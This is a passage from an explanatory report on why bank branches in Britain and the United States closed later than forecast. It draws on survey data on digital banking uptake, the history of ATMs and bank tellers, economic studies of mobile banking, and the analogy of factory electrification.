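The people most affected are older or disabled, have mental health conditions or low incomes, struggle with digital services, or are going through a crisis. Lloyd listed the harms as extra expense and time, stress, lost confidence and risk-taking, but said he could not estimate the total. Relatives and carers often do the banking for people who can't manage an app, which hides the need, and vulnerable customers may not tell their bank about their circumstances. The public responses are also a weak guide to how many people are affected,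 since people who had lost a branch had more reason to write in. Of those who responded, 58% named older people as needing in-person service.

Lloyd recommended a new legal duty on the larger providers of current accounts to ensure reasonable access to essential in-person banking, and wider powers for the FCA to enforce it. The Treasury would set the policy. Banks would have to look for gaps in each community, consult councils and charities about them, and fill them. Both kinds of service would have to meet set standards. He hoped for pilots in 2027 and expected the rules to take effect in 2028.

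He also noted that customers ultimately pay for branches, and that better apps and telephone lines could mean fewer people need them. The proposed duty therefore covers the service and lets banks choose the building.

The government accepted the central recommendation the same day and promised to legislate. It has not yet decided what counts as "reasonable access", and that definition will determine how much the law costs the banks. The plan does not guarantee that any particular branch will stay open (Eastern Eye, *New UK Banking Rules Could Change Access to Local Bank Branches*, 2026).

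### Other explanations for the gap

In 1995 Britain's major firms had about one branch for every 3,700 people, and the United States had one banking office for every 3,309. On the broad official count, Britain now has about one for every 10,000, compared with one for every 4,500 in the United States. Britain's steeper decline therefore can't be explained simply by its having started with too many branches.

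Population growth helps explain the rise in American branches but not the later divergence between the two countries. Between 1995 and 2005 the population grew by about 11% in the United States and 4% in Britain, so American banks had more new suburbs to serve. Over the past ten years both populations have grown by roughly 6%, but British banks have closed branches several times as fast as American banks.

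Market concentration fits better. Dick counted about 20 banks in the average American city in 1999, and a bank that closed a branch there risked losing its customers to a nearby rival. Riegle-Neal also limited concentration by barring mergers that would give a bank more than 10% of the nation's deposits, and Johnson and Rice noted that Bank of America had already reached that limit. A bank at the limit has to attract new customers itself, for example by opening branches. In Britain a handful of groups own most of the network, and they closed branches at the same time. Which? found 55 parliamentary constituencies with no branch, where a dissatisfied customer has no nearby rival to switch to.

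Concentration alone can't explain the timing of closures, since the British market was already concentrated when closures were slow. The value of local deposits may explain part of it. In 2007 savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a bank that had relied on borrowing from financial markets, and French and colleagues describe how banks with many branches and local savers came through the crisis better. Branches briefly looked like an asset again, and closures slowed. In the United States, the argument that branches bring in cheap deposits persisted throughout.

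Ownership also made a difference. Between 1989 and 2012 the major building societies closed a third of their branches, while the major banks closed 43%. Nationwide, the largest building society, has promised to keep all its branches open until 2030, and it now has more branches than any other single brand. It has no shareholders pressing for lower costs, though it also gains customers when its rivals close branches.

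Bank branches have mostly closed more slowly in the rest of Europe than in Britain. The European Union had 122,889 bank offices at the end of 2025, or about one for every 3,700 people, according to the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026). The total fell 2.6% during the year. Offices declined in 23 of the 27 countries, at rates from 0.2% to more than 12%, although all of them have access to much the same technology and share much of their banking law. A decline can also reverse for a while. Australia lost many branches in the 1990s and then added some in the 2000s, according to Banking Day's *UK branch numbers fall 40 per cent*.

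### What regulation delayed

Laws delayed closures in a few identifiable cases. The Riegle-Neal Act added as many as about 6,000 American branches when forecasters expected technology to reduce their number, and the Community Reinvestment Act probably kept some open in poorer city neighbourhoods.

One British case looks similar. After the financial crisis, European competition rules required RBS to sell 316 branches as a condition of its government rescue. RBS never managed to sell them and still had 307 in 2016, although NatWest, in the same group, had been closing branches for decades. But that small network had hardly shrunk before the requirement either, so the requirement may have had little effect.

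Most British protection came too late to delay many closures. An earlier version of Which?'s *Bank branch closures* counted 5,970 closures since January 2015, at about 54 a month, which dates it to early 2024. So at least 87% of the closures between January 2015 and June 2026 came before the cash rules took effect. The wider duty that Lloyd proposed would not begin until 2028.

British banks were free to close half their branches in 1995 and had telephone banking and cash machines to replace them, but they took more than twenty years to do it. Regulation can't have caused the delay, because almost none restricted closures, so customers, the technology or the banks themselves must explain most of it.

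## How much did trust, habit and age matter?

Age and distrust both kept some customers using branches, but they mattered less than people often assume. By a rough estimate, 70% of the rise in American mobile banking between 2013 and 2023 came from existing households changing how they banked, and the rest came from younger households replacing older ones. In Britain, only 2% to 3% of account holders now avoid banking online or by app at least partly because they fear fraud. Habit is harder to measure because it can't be distinguished from a real preference for dealing with people until something interrupts it.

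### Three reasons to stay with the teller

Some customers don't use electronic banking because they think money is less safe on a phone. Others have no objection to the app but have never had a reason to try it, and others would use it but lack a phone, a connection or the skill. The usual explanation, that customers "didn't trust" electronic banking, doesn't distinguish between these groups.

Distrust, habit, and lack of skill or equipment should each show up differently in the evidence. Distrust should matter most when customers transfer money, so a wary customer might check a balance on the phone but go to a branch to send £5,000. The habit of using a branch should end when the branch closes and not return. Lack of skill or equipment should become less common as phones get cheaper and simpler, but until then a branch closure leaves the people affected dependent on relatives or the Post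 Office.

Distrust of banks in general can't explain why branches lasted, because people who distrust banks avoid branches as well as apps. According to the FDIC, 15.7% of American households with no bank account in 2023 gave distrust of banks as their main reason for not having one.

### What American households did

Every two years the FDIC and the Census Bureau ask households how they reached their bank accounts over the past 12 months and which method they used most. The latest results, from June 2023, cover 29,483 households. The table shows the percentage of households that relied mainly on each method, among those that had used an account. Most households whose main method isn't listed relied on cash machines.

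| Main way to reach the account | 2013 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 33.3 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Computer or tablet | 33.2 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Mobile phone | 5.5 | 15.1 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 48.3 |

In February 2015 the FDIC argued that branches remained essential, noting that visiting a teller was still the most common method in the 2013 survey. Tellers led by a tenth of a percentage point, and that lead depended on counting computers and phones separately, which together came to 38.7%.

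Lack of a smartphone was not the main obstacle to mobile banking even in 2013, when about 61% of households with accounts had one. Banking Exchange's *Mobile devices give underbanked financial foothold* reports that only 21.7% of "fully banked" households had used a phone for banking. The share was 29.2% among "underbanked" households, which have an account but also use services such as cheque cashers. Underbanked households tend to be poorer, so lack of money wasn't what held fully banked households back. By 2023 three quarters of households with accounts had used mobile banking in the past year.

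In 2023 two thirds of households visited a teller at least once, and 92% used either a teller or a cash machine. Only 3.6% of households used tellers and nothing else. That share was 9.1% among households headed by someone aged 65 or over and 1.5% among the rest.

Reliance on tellers differs most clearly by age, but also by income and education. Tellers were the main way of banking for 30% of the oldest households and 5% of those headed by someone aged 25 to 34. The same was true for 27% of households with incomes under $15,000 and 8% of those with at least $75,000. Some of these differences overlap, because older people tend to have lower incomes and fewer qualifications.

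### How much could generational change explain?

If older customers never changed their habits, banks would have to wait for younger customers to replace them. This process is called *cohort replacement*, and its speed is easy to calculate.

Suppose adults are evenly spread between the ages of 20 and 80, nobody changes how they bank, and everyone who turns 20 adopts the new way. One sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, so use rises by about 1.7 percentage points a year, reaching half of adults after 30 years and all of them after 60.

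The share of households that bank mainly by phone rose by 42.8 percentage points between 2013 and 2023. Younger households replacing older ones could account for at most 16.7 of those points, and 12.8 is a fairer estimate because only about three quarters of the youngest households bank mainly by phone. The other 30 points, or 70% of the rise, came from households that already existed in 2013. A forecast based on generational change alone would have put the 2023 share at about 18%, but the actual share was 48%.

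The survey allows a more direct check because its age bands span ten years, so households in the 25 to 34 band in 2013 were in the 35 to 44 band in 2023.

| Age of householder in 2013 | Mainly mobile in 2013 | Mainly mobile in 2023, ten years older |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 24 | 19.7% | 74.8% |
| 25 to 34 | 12.8% | 66.4% |
| 35 to 44 | 8.6% | 54.7% |
| 45 to 54 | 3.6% | 39.7% |
| 55 and over | about 1% | 19.3% |

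The FDIC interviews different households each time, so these rows follow generations, not individuals. Every generation changed a great deal, but the older ones changed less, so the data only partly support the age explanation.

Some of these households had only moved from a computer to a phone. The share of households that mainly banked electronically, on either device, rose from 38.7% to 68.1%, or 2.9 points a year, and cohort replacement could account for at most 57% of that rise. The true figure must be lower, because some of the departing households already banked online and some of the new ones did not. The share relying mainly on tellers fell by 18.2 points. Replacement alone would have lowered it by only 16.7 points, even if every departing household had relied on tellers and no new one did.

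### Britain's older customers

British evidence also comes from surveys. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked what percentage of personal banking transactions were digital, and the Treasury replied that the government did not hold that figure (Parallel Parliament, *Bank Services*, 2026).

The main source is the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), based on 17,950 interviews, about 4,700 of which covered how people did their banking. The FCA has asked comparable questions since 2017. The table shows the percentage of account holders who had banked neither online nor by app in the previous year, excluding the few who had done no banking.

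| Age | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 22 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| 18 to 24 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 55 to 64 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 65 to 74 | 39 | 26 | 20 | 9 |
| 75 and over | 73 | 45 | 35 | 17 |

People who were in their late sixties in 2017 had moved into the oldest group by 2024, but that alone doesn't explain the bottom row. Everyone aged 75 or over in 2024 had been at least 67 in 2017, when 39% of those aged 65 to 74 and 73% of those older did no digital banking. If nobody had changed their habits, the 2024 figure would have been between those two numbers. It was 17%, so more than half of the people in these generations who did no digital banking in 2017 must have started by 2024, unless the surveys missed many who hadn't.

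The surveys may well have missed some people who don't bank online. Most people complete the FCA's questionnaire online, and only just over 1% of the 2024 interviews were by telephone, although the FCA also helps people who don't use the internet to take part. Age UK, a charity that campaigns for older people, gives a higher figure in its evidence to the 2026 British review. Its *Access to Banking Services Review* (2026) reports that 30% of older people in England had not managed their finances online in the previous three months. That figure covers a shorter period than the FCA's, which is a year, and may include people whose husband or wife runs the accounts.

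Lack of skill or equipment has shrunk even faster. The FCA counted 6.9 million adults (14%) as digitally excluded in 2017 and 1.2 million (2%) in 2024, according to RegTech Analyst's *FCA flags UK’s growing savings gap as 61% of investors hold cash*. Broadly, these people don't use the internet or can barely manage it. They are a smaller group than the 7% of account holders who did no digital banking, so most people who avoid digital banking can use the internet for other things.

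The FCA asked 379 of these non-users for their reasons and let them choose several. The most common was a preference for speaking to someone in person or by phone (41%), followed by concern that digital banking was not secure (37%). Fewer said that it seemed too complicated (17%), that they had limited internet access (13%) or that they did not know how to apply for it or use it (13%). With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about five points either way, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of the rest.

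Non-users' preference for dealing with a person was probably real, not just a polite way of admitting difficulty. It was more common among those with no sign of vulnerability, such as poor health or low financial resilience, than among those with one (51% against 35%).

### Does fear of fraud keep people away?

Security concerns keep a minority of mostly older people from banking digitally. Among British account holders who do no digital banking, 49% of those aged 55 or over cited security, compared with 13% of younger ones. But these non-users make up only 7% of account holders, so the 37% of them who cited security are only 2.6% of all account holders, and many of them gave other reasons as well.

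Among people over 50, worrying about scams is far more common than avoiding online banking. Age UK reports that 75% of them worry about scams sometimes or often. Roughly nine in ten people of about that age bank digitally, judging by the FCA's figures. Even if everyone who doesn't bank online worries about scams, around 65% of people over 50 would still both worry and bank online.

If customers distrusted apps, they should have started checking their balances by app before they started sending money by app. But in 2017, 42% of people who had checked their balance had done so by app, as had 43% of those who had sent money to someone else. By 2024 the figures were 74% and 76%. The comparison is imperfect because people nervous about sending money may not send any, which would leave them out of the second group. App use was lower for paying bills, at 28% in 2017 and 57% in 2024, though bills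 often go through standing arrangements that people have no reason to change.

Customers can also trust a new service too much. Ryan (2026), in *The 'FDIC illusion'*, reports that American consumers trust nonbank payment companies as much as banks, although those companies do not provide the same deposit protection. The FDIC found that half of all households used such services, including PayPal, Venmo and Cash App, in 2023. Among users with a bank account, 14% used them to build savings or keep money safe, compared with 41% of users without one. Customers can evidently trust a company without equivalent legal guarantees, so a forecaster can't assume that trust will develop only after those guarantees exist.

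Some people also try a new provider without relying on it. In Britain, 32% of current account holders aged 25 to 34 had an account with a digital bank in 2024, but only 11% used one as their main account. Distrust of banking apps is an unlikely reason, because 92% of people that age use one. They mostly use an established bank's app, perhaps because moving a salary and regular payments is a nuisance.

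### Interrupted habits

Britain's bank branches closed fastest in 2017, when 63% of account holders had banked face to face in a branch within the past year and 40% went to the same branch at least once a month, so a lack of customers doesn't fully explain the closures. By 2024, only 26% had banked in a branch within the past year, and 18% went at least monthly.

The FCA asked 860 people what they did after a branch they used regularly had closed. Of these, 64% used online or mobile banking more, 27% used cash machines more, 18% went to another branch of the same bank and 18% went to a Post Office. Only 4% moved their account to another provider. This fits habit better than distrust, since many customers changed how they banked once the old way became inconvenient, and very few switched banks to keep banking the old way.

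These answers depend on memory, however. In 2024, 21% of account holders said that a branch they used regularly had closed in the past 12 months. Only 21% had been using a branch monthly in 2022, so for that to be right, almost every regular customer would have had to lose a branch in a single year. Many must have been thinking of earlier closures.

The pandemic was a larger interruption, and it affected people who had never lost a branch. The FDIC found that the share of US households relying mainly on tellers fell from 21.0% in 2019 to 14.9% in 2021, and was 15.1% in 2023. Had it kept falling at its pre-pandemic rate of 7.4% a year, it would have reached 18.0% in 2021 and 15.4% in 2023. On this measure the pandemic brought the change forward by about two years but did not make it larger. The FDIC did not ask households why they had switched, so the evidence that the pandemic caused the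 early drop is its timing.

The share of American households that used a teller at least once in the year fell from 76.4% to 63.4%, then rose to 67.9%, recovering about a third of the loss. Among households headed by someone aged 65 or over, the share relying mainly on tellers fell from 39.2% to 30.5% and was still 30.4% two years later. Many people therefore lost the habit of routine visits, while others went back when they had a reason to.

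Face-to-face banking did not recover in Britain. The share of account holders who banked in person at a branch fell from 49% in early 2020 to 33% in 2022 and 26% in 2024. The most likely reason for the difference is that British banks were closing branches several times as fast, so many customers had no branch to return to. The oldest British customers took up digital banking faster after 2022 than during the pandemic. The share of people aged 75 or over who did not use it fell by 10 points between 2020 and 2022, and by 18 points in the next two years.

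### What people say they want

Many young people say they want bank branches, which is hard to explain by age. Retail Banker International reports that in research by Nationwide, the British building society, 70% of consumers valued branches and about half of people aged 16 to 24 had been frustrated to find their local one closed. Nationwide competes on keeping its branches open, so it benefits from such results.

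Nationwide's own figures give little support to the common view that young people want branches for complicated matters. The top reasons people aged 25 to 34 gave for using a branch were paying in or withdrawing cash (35%), checking a balance (26%) and transferring large sums (22%). Of these, only large transfers might call for advice or reassurance. Some people also support branches for the sake of others, as 41% of those who valued them mentioned their importance to vulnerable customers.

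Behaviour gives a more modest picture. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 20% of people aged 18 to 24 and 18% of those aged 25 to 34 had done any of their routine banking face to face in a branch over the past year. The youngest adults were somewhat more likely than the next group to visit monthly (17% against 12%), which doesn't fit a simple story in which each generation needs branches less. This may be partly because people open accounts and sort out their first problems at that age.

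Many older people want to do some banking in person even though they mainly bank in other ways. Age UK found in 2022 that 75% of people over 65 wanted to do at least one banking task in person, but only 27% banked mainly that way. Among those aged 85 or over, 58% banked mainly in person. Age UK also cites research by the consultancy WPI Economics, published by the Post Office, which has an interest in counter services. Age UK says 48% of people bank in person every month, but later gives the same figure for those who have done so within two years. Both can't be right, and the FCA's figure for monthly visits to a particular branch is 18%.

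People who want a branch but rarely use one are not necessarily mistaken about what they want. A bereavement or a frozen account may happen only once in ten years, so a survey covering 12 months will miss most such events. In 2024 only 6% of British account holders had opened an account in a branch in the previous year, 5% had gone there to resolve a problem other than fraud, and 1% had gone to register a bereavement. Someone can want a branch nearby and still use it too rarely to give the bank much reason to keep it open. Surveys of trust in AI can show a similar gap between attitudes and use, because people who use it every day may still report unease.

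## What else had to change before customers could stop visiting?

Customers could stop visiting a branch only once they had another way to do each errand that took them there. Most Americans reached that point after about 2010. They already had cash machines and home computers, but to deposit a cheque from home they also needed a change in the law, a phone with a camera and a bank's app. Economists call these *complementary assets*, meaning the equipment, skills, rules and reorganised work that a technology needs before it brings much benefit. Their late arrival explains much of the delay in giving up routine visits. It explains less about why banks kept so many branches afterwards, since branches also brought in deposits and loans.

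The usual example is the bank teller. American teller jobs held up for decades after banks installed cash machines, then fell by 44% between 2007 and 2023.

### The cash machine and the teller

The first cash machine in the United States went into a Long Island branch of Chemical Bank in 1969, according to Conversable Economist. Customers took to the machines slowly. Citibank invested $50 million in them in 1977, and a newspaper reported that most customers at a branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller. But a machine transaction cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller's, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Banks could also put machines where the law barred them from opening a branch, because a machine did not legally count as one. The number of machines rose from 31 per million Americans in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000.

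In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen explains why tellers kept their jobs. A branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

The growth in branches offset most of the fall in tellers per branch. For every 100 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,000 tellers, there were later 143 branches with 13 each, or 1,859. Urban teller jobs therefore fell by about 7%, but would have fallen by 35% without the extra branches. Keeping the number of jobs level would have required 54% more branches (20/13 − 1) instead of 43%. Because Bessen's teller figures are rounded, the true fall could be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

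*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that the number of US bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Total employment grew by about 40% in those years, so tellers' share of the workforce fell.

Bessen's figure of 13 tellers per urban branch looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* lists 552,860 tellers in the United States, which had about 89,000 banking offices. That is about six tellers per office, even if none of them worked at credit unions. Urban branches could have averaged 13 only if fewer than half of all branches were urban. His argument depends on the percentage change in tellers per branch, which may still be right.

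Bessen's other explanation was that the job changed. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other products. Autor agreed but warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic". He thought a teller who could count money but not sell was unlikely to do well at a modern bank.

It is harder to tell how many of the new branches the machines caused, because states were loosening their branching laws at the same time, as Autor and Conversable Economist both point out. If banks would have opened all 43 extra branches anyway, they would have needed 143 × 20 = 2,860 tellers without cash machines, so the machines removed about 1,000 jobs, or 35%. If only half the growth had other causes, they would have needed 121.5 × 20 = 2,430 tellers without the machines, which therefore removed about 23% of the jobs.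 In both cases, the actual number of tellers would have been almost the same in 2004 as in 1988.

The savings were big enough to have caused some of the growth in branch numbers. Employing seven fewer tellers at the 2004 average full-time wage of $21,420 saved a branch about $150,000 a year, a useful amount compared with the cost of opening a branch. But looser branching laws probably explain a large part of the growth too, so cash machines probably eliminated more teller jobs than Bessen's account suggests.

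### Oks's case for the smartphone

Oks accepts Bessen's account up to about 2010 but argues that smartphones then let customers stop visiting branches, which cash machines had not. Cash machines took over some of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, where the remaining staff could sell to them. Once customers used a banking app instead, the bank had no one at the counter to sell to. Oks concludes that jobs disappear through "paradigm replacement, not task automation".

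Oks was answering J. D. Vance, the US vice president, who had told an interviewer that the country has more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Oks replies that it has far fewer. Who is right depends on the starting year. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts 339,200 in 2025, so Vance is narrowly right. Oks is right if the comparison starts in 1980, when Autor puts the number at 500,000 and most Americans had yet to use a cash machine.

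Oks gives 332,000 tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. These figures match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, a household survey series that covers only full-time employees. The BLS also surveys employers, who report part-time tellers as well. The employer figures below come from the 2004 edition already cited, the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and the editions for May 2011 and May 2023. The last entry is the base figure for the bureau's employment projections, which draw mainly on the employer survey.

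| Year | Full-time tellers, household survey | All tellers, employer survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 301,000 | 552,860 |
| 2007 | 342,000 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 332,000 | – |
| 2011 | 283,000 | 544,150 |
| 2016 | 235,000 | – |
| 2022 | 164,000 | – |
| 2023 | 163,000 | 340,820 |
| 2025 | 183,000 | 339,200 |

Both surveys show a steep fall in teller numbers, but Oks's series, which comes from the household survey, makes it look steeper. It shows 51% fewer full-time tellers in 2022 than in 2010, or 42% fewer than in 2011. Employers reported 37% fewer tellers in 2023 than in 2011, an average fall of 3.8% a year. The household series is also erratic, because few of the people interviewed are tellers. It shows a 15% rise between 2017 and 2018, which is hard to believe of an occupation in decline.

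The choice of survey matters more for the financial crisis. Oks rules out the crisis as a cause of the fall in tellers because teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But in the employer survey, the number of tellers fell 10% between 2007 and 2011, about a quarter of the whole fall to 2023. Smartphones can't have caused much of that, since few households banked mainly by phone even in 2013. Oks's argument is stronger for the years that followed, because banks recovered but kept cutting tellers.

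Home computers also deserve some of the credit Oks gives the iPhone. In 2013 six times as many households banked mainly by computer as by phone. Oks cites the chief executive of Bank of America, who called the phone a "game changer" compared with the online banking that had existed since the 1990s. The bank's workforce fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but in those years it was also winding down much of the mortgage business it had bought in 2008.

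Oks writes that "as the branch disappeared, so did the teller", but branch closures account for only part of the loss of tellers. Between 2011 and 2025 the number of tellers fell by 38% and the number of banking offices by at most 24%, so the average number of tellers per office fell by at least 18%. This fits his broader point that customers no longer needed the counter, but it also shows that banks kept branches open with fewer tellers.

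He also claims that mobile banking "removed any real reason to have bank branches", which is too strong. Banks still run about 76,000 offices and have lately opened slightly more than they have closed. The number of tellers has barely changed since 2023. The BLS expects it to fall by another 13% by 2035, or 1.4% a year, much more slowly than in the 2010s. It expects more mobile cheque deposits, as well as video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches.

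Commentators now apply the history of bank tellers to AI. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". Oks expects AI to displace few workers while firms fit it into jobs designed for people, and many more once they organise the work around it. He thinks AI, unlike earlier technologies, may eventually be able to do that reorganising itself.

### What a phone needed before it could replace a visit

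Without other changes, a phone app would have shown customers their balance and done little else. The table lists common errands and what Americans needed before they could do them outside a branch. The machine counts come from Autor.

| Errand | What it took | When |
|---|---|---|
| Check a balance or move money | home internet | half of households by 2001 |
| Do the same away from home | a smartphone | iPhone in 2007; 61% of households with bank accounts by 2013 |
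| Get cash, or do without it | cash machines, and shops that take cards | 100,000 machines in 1995 and 400,000 by 2010; card readers that plug into a phone from 2010 |
| Pay in a cheque | a law on cheque images, then a phone camera and app | law passed in 2003; phone deposit from 2009 |
| Open an account | ways to check identity remotely | federal rules in 2003; a 2018 law allowing licence scans nationwide |

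Cheques were the most awkward item, because the paper still had to travel to the paying bank unless the banks had agreed to exchange images. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States grounded its aircraft, and cheques in transit were stranded. Congress passed the Check 21 Act in 2003, and from October 2004 it gave a printed copy of a cheque's image the same legal force as the original. A bank could then send the image electronically and print a copy at the other end if the paying bank still wanted paper.

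The Act helped banks first, but Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits it with making phone deposits possible too. Once banks no longer had to transport the original check, customers could photograph it and keep it. Phone deposits still took another five years to arrive, because few people had a suitable phone until Apple and its rivals began selling them.

Rules that took effect in 2003 let American banks open accounts remotely. A bank could confirm a new customer's identity without seeing a document, for instance by comparing the customer's details with a credit agency's records. Some states restricted copying driving licences, but a 2018 federal law overrode those restrictions, so banks in every state could accept a scan.

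When Deloitte made its forecast in 1995, a careful forecaster could have named several of these obstacles, such as the fact that customers couldn't pay in a cheque by telephone, but few could have foreseen the smartphone. By Deloitte's deadline of 2005, the cheque law was a few months old and phone deposit was four years away. So a list of missing pieces can show that a forecast is too early, but not always by how much, because some of the pieces may not have been invented yet.

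Even with everything in place, some people who adopted the app kept visiting branches. The Financial Brand's *Will The Power of Mobile Make Bank Branches Disappear?* reports a study by the consultancy Bain in which roughly half of the customers who moved to mobile banking said they made fewer branch visits. The other half presumably used their phones for things they would not have visited a branch to do.

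### How many closures can mobile banking explain?

Places with many smartphone users also tend to be younger and richer, which affects branches too, so simply comparing them with other places can't show that phones led banks to close branches. Economists have tried two ways around this problem, and with both they found that mobile banking led to closures, but fewer than Oks's account implies.

Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, used coverage maps for 2007 to 2018 to track the county-by-county spread of 3G, the mobile networks that first made browsing on a phone practical. They compared the change in branch numbers as 3G reached a county with the change over the same period in counties with less coverage. Phone companies might have built first in counties where banks were about to close branches for other reasons, so the researchers also used data on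 lightning strikes. Frequent strikes make a network expensive to maintain, so counties with many of them tended to get 3G later, for a reason unrelated to banking.

According to one paper, full 3G coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4% (1.3% in an earlier version). Banks closed more than twice as many branches in counties with a larger share of people under 55. The quarter of banks that relied least on branches, measured by branches per dollar of deposits in 2007, cut their networks by 4%.

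Koont (2023), in *The Digital Banking Revolution*, studied banks instead of places. Koont recorded by hand when each American commercial bank launched a mobile app, up to 2019, and looked for differences in how exposed banks were to mobile technology before they made any decisions about apps. Koont then used a model of the whole industry to estimate what banking would have looked like without digital services. Compared with that estimate, digital banking led the average bank to close 5.8% of its branches.

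The number of American banking offices fell by 7.7% between 2009 and 2016, and the 3G estimate would explain less than a fifth of that. The estimate is probably too low for mobile banking's whole effect, because comparing counties misses changes that happened in all of them at once. If a bank with customers in every state decides that phones have made a tenth of its branches unnecessary, it may close them wherever leases run out, regardless of local coverage. Customers could also use apps over home internet, without 3G. Both studies end before 2021, the year with the most closures. Koont's figure is an average across banks, most of which are small, so it doesn't translate directly into a national total.

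Mobile money can also lead banks to open more branches. Auriol and González Fanfalone (2024) studied Kenya between 2000 and 2011, when phone companies were signing up local agents who took in and paid out cash for mobile money. They estimate that roughly one new bank branch opened for every seven new agents in an area. Competition from the phone companies pushed banks to expand into places they had neglected. American banks already had branches almost everywhere, so they had less reason to do the same.

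Branch closures hurt older customers more than younger ones. Jiang and colleagues found that after 3G arrived, people under 45 were 24.9% less likely to have no bank account or to rely partly on non-bank services, while people over 45 were 12.6% more likely to. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, points out that older people in counties with younger populations are worst off, because the number of branches that stay open depends on their neighbours' habits.

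### Why branches kept their value after the transactions left

Once routine banking had moved to phones, the customers who still visited branches were those who needed them most, and they were less likely to switch banks over price. According to Jiang and colleagues, the average bank responded to full 3G coverage by paying depositors 0.07 percentage points more and cutting loan prices by 0.07 to 0.37 points. Banks with unusually many branches for their deposits instead paid savers less and charged borrowers more. They were in effect charging more for a service that had become scarcer, which helps to explain why some banks invested in branches while others closed them.

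Deposits gave banks a larger reason to keep branches. Savers who have a branch nearby and are used to visiting one tend to leave their money there even when other banks pay more. In follow-up work, Koont and others found that banks with digital services lost more deposits when interest rates rose. How much loyal savers are worth to a bank depends on interest rates. If savers with $64.3 million at a branch, the average for 2005, accept 2 percentage points less than the bank would pay to borrow elsewhere, the branch saves the bank about $1.3 million a year before its running costs. That saving almost disappears when rates are close to zero, as they were for most of the years from 2009 to 2021. American rates rose above 5% in 2023, and net branch openings returned about two years later, which fits this explanation but proves little on its own.

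Branch staff can also judge some borrowers better than software can. In Koont's model, digital banking cut the losses banks should expect on each dollar lent to high-income borrowers by 48%, but more than doubled them for low-income borrowers. Koont's explanation is that banks lending through an app lose some of their ability to weigh information that is hard to put into a form. These estimates use loan data up to 2019, so newer software may have narrowed the gap.

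The clearest evidence comes from small firms, whose needs Bessen thought were the hardest for machines to meet. In a 2019 study, the economist Hoai-Luu Nguyen looked at neighbourhoods where two merging banks each had a branch, since the merged bank often closed one for reasons unrelated to local demand. After a closure, new lending to small businesses nearby fell by about a tenth and stayed lower for up to six years. The effect faded within about six miles. Lending should have recovered quickly if online applications were a good substitute for knowing the branch manager, but the closures took place in the 2000s, before most of the technologies in the table above had spread.

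Koont found that well-off mortgage borrowers readily used banks with no local office, and that companies moved large deposits to banks with good digital services. Mid-sized banks, with fairly good apps and fairly good branches, gained the most. A customer who pays bills on an app but wants to discuss a mortgage in person needs a bank that offers both.

### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to electric motors.

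In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who first bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most owners didn't want to scrap a steam factory that still worked, so they waited until it wore out. New and growing industries switched first.

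Oks refers in passing to the electrification of factories. Putting a cash machine in a branch was like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts, and moving banking onto phones was like redesigning the factory. A factory owner could rebuild when the money allowed, but a bank also had to wait for Congress, phone makers and its customers, none of whom it controlled. Its old branches also still attracted deposits, whereas a worn-out steam engine did not bring a factory orders.

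Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why such delays also make a new technology look disappointing in the statistics. Firms spend heavily on training, software and new ways of working before they see a return. National accounts record the spending but miss much of what it builds, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the returns arrive. The three economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and they estimate that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. A bank that launched an app in 2010 went through the same phase. It paid for the app and all its branches at once, and saved money only as it cut tellers and closed offices.

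## Are the famous failures a fair sample of forecasts?

The famous failures are not a fair sample. People remember the forecasts about branches, paper and cash because they looked foolish for decades. Some forecasts from the same years came true but are rarely mentioned, and others, such as those for mobile phones, were far too cautious. Anyone who adjusts new forecasts using only the famous failures will therefore expect too much delay.

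In 1995, the year of Deloitte's forecast about branches, Phil Lemmons, editor in chief of PC World, told the Washington Post that online banking would be "a very big phenomenon, on the scale of automated-teller machines", but that people would still need a machine to get cash. He gave no date, but he was right on both points. By 2023 most American households with bank accounts used them mainly by phone or computer. Elon University keeps Lemmons's remark in its database.

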